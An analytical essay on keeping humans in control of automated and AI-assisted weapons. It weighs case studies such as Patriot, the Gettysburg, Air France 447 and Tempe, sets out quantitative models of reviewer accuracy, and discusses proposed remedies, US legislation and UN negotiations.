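The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice they would have done better to follow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report it in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, far more often than automation bias. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

The 45 per cent is probably too high. The paper says the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four out of nine, would produce 1,560 trials, and the paper reports 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the paper reports 516. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant and the AI already agreed. If so, someone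 who was right from the start and kept that answer counts as having rejected correct advice.

The paper's military example is also doubtful, because it repeats the claim that Aegis identified Iran Air 655 as civilian, a claim the Navy's investigation doesn't support. Air France 447 is a better example, because the stall warning was correct and the crew did not act on it. So is the Waymo car in Austin that stayed stopped for a school bus until a remote worker told it there was no active signal.

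Both errors matter when deciding whether a human check is worth having. Let *a* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. If both errors are equally harmful and rejecting a recommendation reverses the decision, the reviewer improves on the machine only when:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *r*

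If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one for most rejections to be correct. At 99 per cent, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely.

People in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave fell far short of this. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 12.4 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 1.6. Participants who earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each one was right rejected 42.3 per cent of wrong answers and 7.8 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 5.4. By this calculation, the first group would improve on a machine's accuracy only if it was below about 62 per cent, and the second only if it was below about 84 per cent.

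The answer changes if one error is much worse than the other. Suppose a wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as a missed target. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the required ratio then falls from 19 to 1.9, and the paid group would be worth having, though the unpaid group still wouldn't. But for a battery facing a real missile, refusing to fire may be the worse error, and the reviewer then has to be even better at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct calls. Commanders also rarely learn at once whether a decision was right, so the paid group's result may be hard to reproduce.

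### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Air France 447.

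The Tempe crash fits much of this description. Uber made all the decisions that left a pedestrian's safety to one operator, and it had months to reconsider them. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, who had seconds to make up for those decisions, and did not charge Uber.

Vasquez could have braked at any moment, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone explains why blaming only Vasquez was unfair, but it doesn't make her blameless. The NTSB faulted both her and Uber, which divided responsibility more accurately than the criminal case did.

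The Gettysburg's captain fits this pattern less well. He decided to fire, and he was responsible for his crew's training and for whether they reported faults. He had much more control over the conditions on his ship than Vasquez had over Uber's software. The investigators and the fleet commander also didn't put all the blame on him, and it isn't clear that the Navy punished him.

The operator doesn't always take all the blame. A Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash in Key Largo, and a French court convicted Airbus and Air France despite the pilots' mistakes. In both cases, families of the dead or prosecutors could take a company to court and make it disclose how it had designed the system or trained people to use it. By contrast, the Navy controlled most of what the public learned about the Gettysburg. Its summary leaves out the equipment faults and so fits Elish's description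 more closely than the full investigation does.

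## How far lessons from roads and airliners apply to war

Militaries disclose so little that anyone predicting how automated weapons will fail has to use civilian evidence. Cummings has made the most direct argument for doing so.

### Cummings's argument

Cummings doesn't number the steps in her February 2026 paper, but they come down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weapons would use the same kinds of AI as self-driving cars, above all neural networks that interpret camera images and other sensor data.
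2. Self-driving cars have failed in ways that their designers discovered only on public roads.
3. Weapons act too fast for people to oversee them.
4. Militaries therefore shouldn't let unpredictable AI control weapons unless they test it far more thoroughly than they do now.

The claim that civilian and military systems share technology mostly concerns future weapons, since Cummings accepts that rule-based software still runs most current ones. The claim that flaws are discovered in real use is well supported for cars but fits the Patriot missile system less well, since the Army's own tests had exposed Patriot's misclassifications before 2003.

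The claim about speed is too broad. It holds for a missile that arrives in seconds, but not for the school in Minab, which had been in a database for years. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that rely on learned perception and leave people very little time.

In an earlier paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings describes neural networks as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input gives a different output every time. That is often true of chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, but nobody can reliably predict its answer to a new one. Her argument depends only on that unpredictability with new inputs.

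In the earlier paper, she also calls for a moratorium on generative AI in the control of any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, or make things up. In the 2026 paper, she opposes banning AI from weapons altogether because the same AI can run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route. This is a weak reason, because a government can forbid one use of a technology and allow the others, as her own moratorium would.

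### Generative models since GPT-4

Cummings's figures for generative models are old. She writes that GPT-4, released in 2023, gets at best 53 per cent of spatial reasoning tasks right. Her earlier paper shows that this figure comes from tests of programs that generate images from text, which scored between 7.9 and 53.3 per cent. GPT-4's success rate in a route-planning test was 10.3 per cent, or 14.7 per cent when researchers had it visualise the grid.

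Newer models do much better but still do worse than people. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 solved 50 per cent of a set of spatial puzzles. The best model in the original study solved 36 per cent, and people solved about 79 per cent. On the wider range of tasks in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61 and people scored 88. *How Far Are Large Multimodal Models from Human-Level Spatial Action?* (2026) tested navigation above a city and found that newer models consistently beat older ones from the same family, but models trained to turn images and instructions into movements did worse than chance.

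*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found that leading models were good at locating objects but weaker at working out what the objects are for. A targeting analyst needs both skills, for example to recognise that markings on the ground belong to a playground. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may already be smaller. Cummings's claim that generative models can't reliably do mathematics is even more out of date.

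Her concern about reliability has held up better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that models' reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy, and hardly at all on one of the two sets of tasks. The difference matters when a system has to succeed every time. A model that succeeds in nine out of ten independent attempts has a 99.999 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, but only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding all five times.

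Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, is much less worried than Cummings about autonomy in general. But in an interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he agreed that language models are unsuited to running autonomous weapons and said the Pentagon wasn't using them for that.

### An enemy who deceives the sensors

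Other road users surprise a driverless car but seldom try to fool it, whereas an enemy will try to fool military software. ARI cites an experiment in which pieces of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, so that the software learns the wrong label before anyone deploys it.

The civilian lesson is stronger in war, because crash rates understate how often a weapon could fail. Suppose a classifier misreads one scene in 1,000. A car meets such scenes by chance, so its classifier errs 0.1 per cent of the time. An enemy who finds one of those scenes can reproduce it repeatedly, making the classifier wrong nearly every time.

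Adding other types of sensor may not solve the problem. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an enemy would then have to fool more sensors at once, but each additional input gives the enemy more ways to manipulate the software. They consider it an open question which effect is larger.

An enemy can also exploit situations a machine has no rules for. Cummings recounts that in 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and its remote operators could not react in time because of the delay in their link to it.

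ARI concludes that people must stay involved because they can recognise tricks that fool software. A driver could see that a road sign had been altered with tape, but an air-defence operator who sees only the computer's symbol could not spot a similar trick.

### Scarce and shifting data

Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, and each mile can supply data for the next version of the software. Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles in a month of war in 2003. Militaries can stage exercises, but these reflect their own assumptions about how the enemy will behave.

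Training data can also come from the wrong place. According to ARI, the image-recognition software in Project Maven was trained mainly on footage of Afghanistan. When the US military tried to track refugees in Ukraine with it in 2022, it was of little use until new satellite images of Ukraine were added to its training data.

The lesson from roads and airliners applies even more strongly to military systems that learn from data, because data on war is scarce. Scarcity matters less for rule-based systems, although engineers can also write rules that don't fit the war being fought, as they did with Patriot's rules for anti-radiation missiles.

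Horowitz describes a narrower approach, in which a weapon carries a classifier trained on one kind of target, such as Russian tanks, and ignores everything else. This approach needs less varied data and is easier to test. But the enemy can change a tank's appearance by welding a cage over it, and the classifier may then miss the tank or need retraining.

### Trained crews

Lessons about careless drivers apply less strongly to war, because a military can select its operators, drill them and punish them for inattention, while Tesla sells cars to anyone with a licence. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public.

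Airline pilots are a closer comparison to soldiers than drivers are, because they are also selected and trained. The lessons from aviation still apply strongly, since the crews of the 737 MAX and Air France 447 struggled with failures they had not practised. Training can even make automation bias worse, as when the Army's rote drills taught Patriot crews to trust a faulty system.

Automation may also reduce the number of people who know enough to question it. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) draws on interviews with military intelligence staff, who said that senior analysts develop their judgement through years of routine junior work, the work that planners most want to automate. Bellotti worked for a company that sold AI to the military, so her warning runs somewhat against her employer's interest. It is still a prediction, and she doesn't measure any loss of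 skill.

### Secrecy

Commercial aviation became safer partly because airlines, manufacturers and regulators shared accident reports. Secrecy makes that lesson harder to apply to weapons, because it prevents outside engineers from spotting a fault and allies from learning that their own weapons have it too.

A military can keep faults secret from the public and still learn from them internally. A navy can order every captain to report faults, while rival car companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Yet the Gettysburg's crew did not properly report the ship's IFF failures, even though secrecy was no obstacle to sharing them within the navy.

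### No safe place to stop

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can usually stop. That is a reasonable default, although the Cruise accident and the San Francisco power cut showed that designers still have to choose when and where the car stops. Holding fire is a riskier default for a warship, because the ship may be hit while it waits.

A simple calculation shows why neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *M* the number of people a real missile would kill if nobody stopped it, and *W* the number the crew would kill by shooting at the wrong aircraft. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when:

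*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28 people, so this example sets *M* at 28. If the track might instead be a jet with a crew of two, like the Tornado, firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire once the chance of a missile exceeds 7 per cent. If it might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold is 91 per cent. The calculation counts only deaths and assumes that the shot always destroys its target and that nothing else would stop the missile.

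The civilian lesson that a machine should stop when in doubt therefore does not apply to missile defence. Designers can still look for less harmful responses, such as releasing decoys or jamming a missile's guidance. These may save a ship and are much less likely than firing to kill anyone if the suspected missile turns out to be a friendly aircraft.

The lesson applies to planned strikes, because the planner can leave a doubtful building off the list and check it again the next day. It applies only partly to weapons that lose contact with their operators. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that continue to the target on their own if Russian jamming cuts the link over the last kilometre. If such a drone aborted instead, Ukraine would lose the drone and the attack. That may do serious harm to the soldiers the drone was protecting, but the harm is seldom as immediate as when a missile hits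 a ship.

### Speed imposed by the enemy and speed chosen by commanders

In missile defence, the attacker determines how quickly the defender must decide. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds. If an interceptor needs 30 of those seconds to reach it, the crew has 70 seconds to decide. That may be enough for one missile, but if ten arrive together and the same person has to approve every shot, that person has an average of seven seconds for each.

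Defence against a large missile attack is the best case for automatic fire. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have used such defences since the early 1980s. One is Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. The useful human decisions come earlier, when a commander chooses where to allow automatic fire and against which kinds of track. The civilian cases support making these decisions earlier, since people did badly when designers relied on them to catch an error in the last few seconds.

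Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, suggests in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. The contrast is reasonable, but an uncluttered sky isn't enough to prevent mistakes. In the Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns, crews fired on friendly or civilian aircraft because the aircraft were flying where the crews expected an attack.

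In planned strikes, commanders largely choose the pace. NDTV reports that AI cut targeting decisions in the Iran war from days to seconds, while officials made the weaker claim that it cut the time to compile target lists from hours to minutes. Neither figure is evidence that the enemy's actions made such speed necessary. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a building 900 kilometres away, so skipping a ten-minute review cuts the total time from 70 minutes to 60. The saving is smaller if staff review the target while others prepare the missile.

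Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that often only a person prone to automation bias separates a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon. That fairly describes cases where the person approves the system's output without checking it. But someone reviewing a planned strike can have hours to look for independent evidence, if commanders allow it, while a crew under missile attack does not have that time. ARI recognises this difference by exempting time-critical defences from the minimum decision time it wants Congress to impose.

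Some decisions don't fit either group. Forces attacking a gunman in a street or a missile launcher that is about to fire have a deadline. In those cases the question is how many minutes they actually have, which may be more than they planned for.

### The argument from military competition

Supporters of faster automation argue that a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, AI can shorten the time needed to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide.

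The piece's best evidence comes from cyber security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to approve each repair may be too late. According to the piece, this argument is harder to make for lethal force, where a mistake can't be undone.

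The competitive argument for acting faster is persuasive for missile defence and for drones under heavy jamming, because waiting may mean losing the ship or the drone. It is much weaker for planned strikes, where approval is a small share of the total time. Acting faster also helps only if the action is right. By Hawley's account, new restrictions effectively took Patriot out of the war after a Patriot battery killed Nathan White. That avoidable mistake reduced the coalition's defensive capability more than a few seconds of checking would have.

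A reviewer can check the one fact most likely to expose an error without redoing all the machine's work. At Minab that meant checking a recent photograph, and near Karbala it meant checking the speed of the track. Such a check would address The Cipher Brief's concern that reviewers lose the time the machine saved if they redo all its work, and contribute little if they don't.

Competition will probably keep pushing militaries towards automation. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. An agreement could reduce that fear, but support for one has fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries signed a declaration on military AI at a 2024 summit, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor.

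### Human error without automation

People also kill the wrong targets when no computer is involved. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He ordered his men to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he still wants a person to make the decision. His case shows that human judgement is a poor standard of safety by itself, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better in the same smoke and confusion.

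The more useful comparison is between a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. Jatho and Kroll imagine a targeting system that is right 98 per cent of the time and a trained soldier who is right 88 per cent of the time. Suppose both classify the same 1,000 targets as either military or civilian, and their errors are unrelated. On average, the machine would get 20 wrong, both would be wrong about only 2.4 targets, and they would disagree about 135.

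If an analyst can correctly settle every disagreement between the soldier and the machine, the pair makes 2.4 mistakes instead of 20. Planners of a deliberate campaign can find time to investigate the 135 disagreements, but a ship's crew under attack cannot. The soldier also has to judge each target before seeing the machine's answer, because otherwise automation bias may lead the soldier to repeat the machine's errors.

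### Automation and flight safety

Air travel is the strongest evidence that automation can save lives, though automation accounts for only part of the fall in deaths. Accidents involving automation don't by themselves show that weapons would be safer without it.

But airliners became safer under conditions that weapons lack. They fly similar routes millions of times a year, people rarely try to deceive them, and investigators publish what went wrong. They also had decades to mature. Cummings writes that military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI has had no comparable period of military development. Her dates are rough, since American reconnaissance drones flew over Vietnam in the 1960s, but engineers could still learn from those early drones' long record of failures.

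Bellotti argues that automation makes failures rarer but more serious, because one error can spread through many connected systems. Airline statistics don't support this, since the overall risk of death fell along with the number of accidents. The argument is more plausible for weapons that share software and fight at the same time. A person who misreads a screen endangers the aircraft near one ship, but an identification fault shared by a fleet can endanger friendly aircraft near every ship in it.

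## What could keep humans in control of automated force

The simplest of six remedies for the failures in these cases is to check another source before firing. A crew at sea can do this even when it can't repair an identification fault that its whole fleet shares. None of the six would have prevented every failure, and several take time that a crew under attack doesn't have.

### A second source before an irreversible action

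Checking a second source works only if that source wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first. The check can be limited to the fact most likely to expose a mistake. The Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier which jets it was expecting, and a recent photograph would have shown the Minab planners a playground. The redesigned 737 MAX does this automatically, comparing two sensors before it moves the tail.

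Checking targets before planned strikes would take a modest amount of staff time. If someone spends ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent image, the list takes about 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour day. Software could do part of this, as Palantir's new function already does. Summers wants allied governments to make sure the technology that speeds up targeting also improves oversight.

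Taking time to check with a second source is riskier in missile defence. If a ship's crew has 70 seconds to decide, a 20-second call leaves 50, but the crew couldn't make a separate call for each of ten missiles. The second source can also be wrong. If the carrier's staff mistake an incoming missile for one of their jets, the crew will hold fire when it should shoot.

### Displays that show what isn't working

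A display could show which sources support each label, how old their data is and whether they are working. The Gettysburg's display might have shown "no IFF reply, IFF unreliable" instead of "unknown". In the Minab case, reviewers would have seen how many years ago the entry was last checked.

Software can sometimes detect a failed sensor by checking it against something the crew already knows. Suppose IFF normally misses 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, and a ship queries ten aircraft that it has already identified by radio. If misses are independent, the chance that a working system would get no reply from five or more of them is less than one in a million. If that happened, the display could warn the crew that a missing reply is now weak evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. Without that warning, a displayed estimate such as "93 per cent missile" would only make the error more convincing.

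The main drawback is clutter, which was already a problem on Flight 447's warning screen. The Paris appeal court and the Aegis engineer Matt Jaffe are among those who have called for clearer displays. A display can't help a supervisor who isn't looking at it, so some carmakers also monitor the driver with a camera.

### Limits on place, time, target and rate

Limits on automatic fire move the human decision earlier. A commander might allow it only against one kind of missile, over one stretch of sea, for the next half-hour, and require someone to renew permission after two shots. Summers notes that automated air defences already work within narrow conditions that people set in advance.

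The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. It asks states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A narrower definition of the target type might well have saved the Tornado, which matched Patriot's overly broad rules for anti-radiation missiles. Limiting the rate of fire protects against errors that nobody has noticed yet. If people take five minutes to stop a faulty system that fires once a minute, it can fire five times or more, but only once if it has to wait after each shot until someone confirms what it hit. People aboard the Gettysburg decided to fire, but the same rule would have protected the second jet.

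The rule would also apply during a real attack, when a ship that pauses after its first shot may be hit by the second missile. Rate limits therefore suit drones that hunt ground targets better than they suit missile defence. An enemy who learns any of these limits can plan around them.

### Practice with hidden faults

Instructors can secretly introduce a fault during an exercise, for example by deleting the IFF replies of friendly aircraft, and see whether the crew notices. Crews encounter real faults too rarely to learn to spot them on the job. Suppose an operator stands 200 watches a year and IFF misleads the crew in one watch out of 1,000. The operator would encounter the fault about once in five years, and would probably have moved to another post by then. With 40 practice watches a year and a hidden fault in one out of ten, the operator would encounter a fault four times a year.

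The experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gives this idea some support, since people caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. Hawley's criticism of rote drills is also consistent with it. Varied practice might also have helped the crew of Air France 447, whose training left out the confusing messages they received.

This remedy requires staff and time. Soldiers have to stay in a post long enough to become good at it, and ships have to train together more than the Gettysburg and its carrier had. The Navy has since started new training but hasn't said whether it includes hidden faults. Exercises also need cases in which the computer is right and the crew is tempted to overrule it, as on the Vincennes. Otherwise crews may learn to distrust every warning.

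### Certification and physical test ranges

Cummings argues that people need to certify fast weapons before deployment because they can't supervise them directly. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, since driverless cars revealed some of their worst faults only on real roads. She concedes that ranges are expensive and suggests that governments and companies share the cost. She also wants the UN, NATO and interested countries to write specific test protocols together, to make up for cuts in the United States.

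Much of the expense comes from the number of trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, because a weapon with exactly that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999 to the power of 3,000). At an illustrative $20,000 a trial, that would cost $60 million, and a software update could force testers to repeat much of the work. Testers can run many of the trials in simulation if tests on a range show that the simulation is realistic, but Cummings objects to relying on simulation alone.

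Certification prevents harm only if the certifier can refuse to approve a system. The Army kept using Patriot even though its own tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft. The certifier also has to test the system with an ordinary crew. The FAA certified the 737 MAX even though Boeing hadn't realistically tested its assumption about how pilots would respond. Certification would also have done little for the Gettysburg if the ship's equipment deteriorated after entering service.

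### Incident reports and independent investigators

A military body modeled on the NTSB would collect reports of accidents and near misses, investigate the serious ones from outside the chain of command, and publish what it safely could. The NTSB can't order changes, but it can embarrass those who ignore its recommendations, as it did with Tesla.

Such a body would be most useful for faults that many units share, such as the Gettysburg's IFF fault. If ships had pooled their reports, the Navy might have recognised the pattern in time. Cummings wants countries that jointly test military AI to share data and lessons.

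Congress is considering weaker versions. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House version would set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and correct them, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Neither account mentions independent investigators. The House programme might also miss faults in conventional software, such as that of Patriot and Aegis, depending on how the Pentagon defines AI.

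The serious objection to publishing faults is that enemies can learn what to exploit. Investigators with security clearances could send their full findings to the services and to allies, and publish a summary. The summary would also need an independent author, since the Navy's own summary on the Gettysburg left out IFF.

### Approving each strike or deciding in advance

Some of these remedies help a person judge each attack, while others involve decisions made beforehand. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute approval is the least reliable safeguard in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers must judge whether a van is the threat from its movements, the time of day and local habits. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can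 in principle build them into a model, and that if they amount to intuition under stress, they are a poor reason to overrule the model.

Any rule for opening fire has to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should set that balance beforehand, in line with the law and the rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than second-guess individual shots. He would extend accountability to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it, using the distinctions military justice already makes between mistake, negligence and intent.

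Santoro's argument is most persuasive when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but people sometimes know more. The Gettysburg's carrier was expecting its jets, and a model can't use a fact that nobody has given it. Santoro also argues that a situation too novel for a model will defeat a hurried person. He may be right, but a person can be useful without being more accurate than the model. If the two make different mistakes, their disagreement is a reason to look again, provided there is time.

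A balance set in advance can also become outdated, because the share of alarms that are real depends on how many missiles the enemy is firing. Someone has to adjust the settings as the war changes.

A monitor can detect systemic failure only if there are enough engagements to show a pattern. Suppose a system normally errs in 1 per cent of engagements and a fault raises that to 10 per cent. A monitor who intervenes after two errors in 20 engagements would catch the fault only 61 per cent of the time, even if he learned of every error immediately. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, too few to show a pattern. Santoro's form of monitoring is much better suited to a campaign of thousands of strikes.

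Cummings also doubts that people can supervise fast weapons, but she has much less confidence in designers, who did not foresee driverless cars' most common crashes. Without the testing she wants, nobody would know whether a system had achieved the balance that Santoro's commanders chose.

Others think people should never delegate certain decisions to machines. The *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues for reserving some decisions to humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Her bill would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and require detailed records of how targets were selected, according to Gizmodo.

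In a letter about the defence bill, the leaders of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others asked Congress to require that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office questions whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires, such as whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm to civilians.

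The moral form of this view doesn't depend on accuracy, so test results can't refute it. Missile defence is the difficult case, because the demand in the letter, taken literally, would forbid Patriot's automatic mode, although ARI's own policy paper exempts urgent defences from its minimum decision time. For planned strikes, the two sides are closer than they seem, because commanders can fix the rules in advance and still have someone check each target.

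### American rules

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Santoro points out that the requirement doesn't make a person approve every attack. A commander could satisfy it by setting tight limits and then switching a weapon to automatic.

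The 2023 text is more specific and calls for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, operator training and clear feedback on a system's status. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review, and this is the kind of work Patriot and Aegis do. The directive does not cover planning software such as Maven.

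The draft that the Senate committee approved in June 2026 would repeat the phrase about human judgement and add details, such as methods for stopping a system and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could show how a site like the school in Minab got on to a target list. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the proposed rules would also cover decision-support software. The draft would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. That is less reassuring after Air France 447, when the crew had to take manual control without understanding the problem.

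The table compares the rules in force with the draft as the Arms Control Association describes it:

| Remedy | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Second source before firing | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Displays of old data and failed sensors | Feedback on system status | "Adequate monitoring data" |
| Limits in advance | Time and area, but not rate of fire | Supervision and a means of stopping |
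| Practice with hidden faults | Training, but not hidden faults | Not mentioned |
| Certification | Senior review and realistic tests, with exemptions | Writes the review into law and sets test criteria |
| Incident investigation | Not required | A repository, but no independent investigators |

Neither column requires physical test ranges. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a section on a test repository and regional test hubs, which might supply some. ARI complains that the House draft doesn't strengthen the requirements for human oversight.

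None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed that month to open debate on its own bill. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

The Pentagon has been preparing for more autonomy. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

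In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive itself, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* gives the deadline as 90 days. That period ended in September, apparently without a published revision.

Testing is losing resources at the same time. Cummings writes that the US government has significantly reduced its AI testing workforce, though she gives no numbers. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks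 to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This command would help judge weapons that it wanted to use, and it could misjudge them as Boeing did when it rated the hazards of its own product.

Defence Secretary Hegseth has also shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in a September memo he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. He asked for legal reviews within ten days and barred the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

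Delay can kill people when enemy drones are attacking. But a review done for one place may not hold in another where more friendly aircraft are flying or the identification equipment has deteriorated. The rule's safety depends on whether reviewers count such differences as material changes.

### The UN weapons talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Countries instead agreed in Geneva on 21 November to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

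About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an agreement, but that vote couldn't bind the states that opposed one.

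The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare for talks outside the UN framework. Campaigners used such talks to secure the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Some of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons could also stay out of a treaty on them.

The Geneva agreement requires none of the six remedies. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and will now develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. If the final text follows the ICRC's proposals, it would impose limits in advance and ban some weapons.

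Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Its rule that commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians comes closest to requiring an independent check. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike relied on a similar duty when it faulted American forces for not checking the target thoroughly enough. A new instrument might not affect such cases, because the talks on one concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and a person approved the attack both at Minab and on the Gettysburg.
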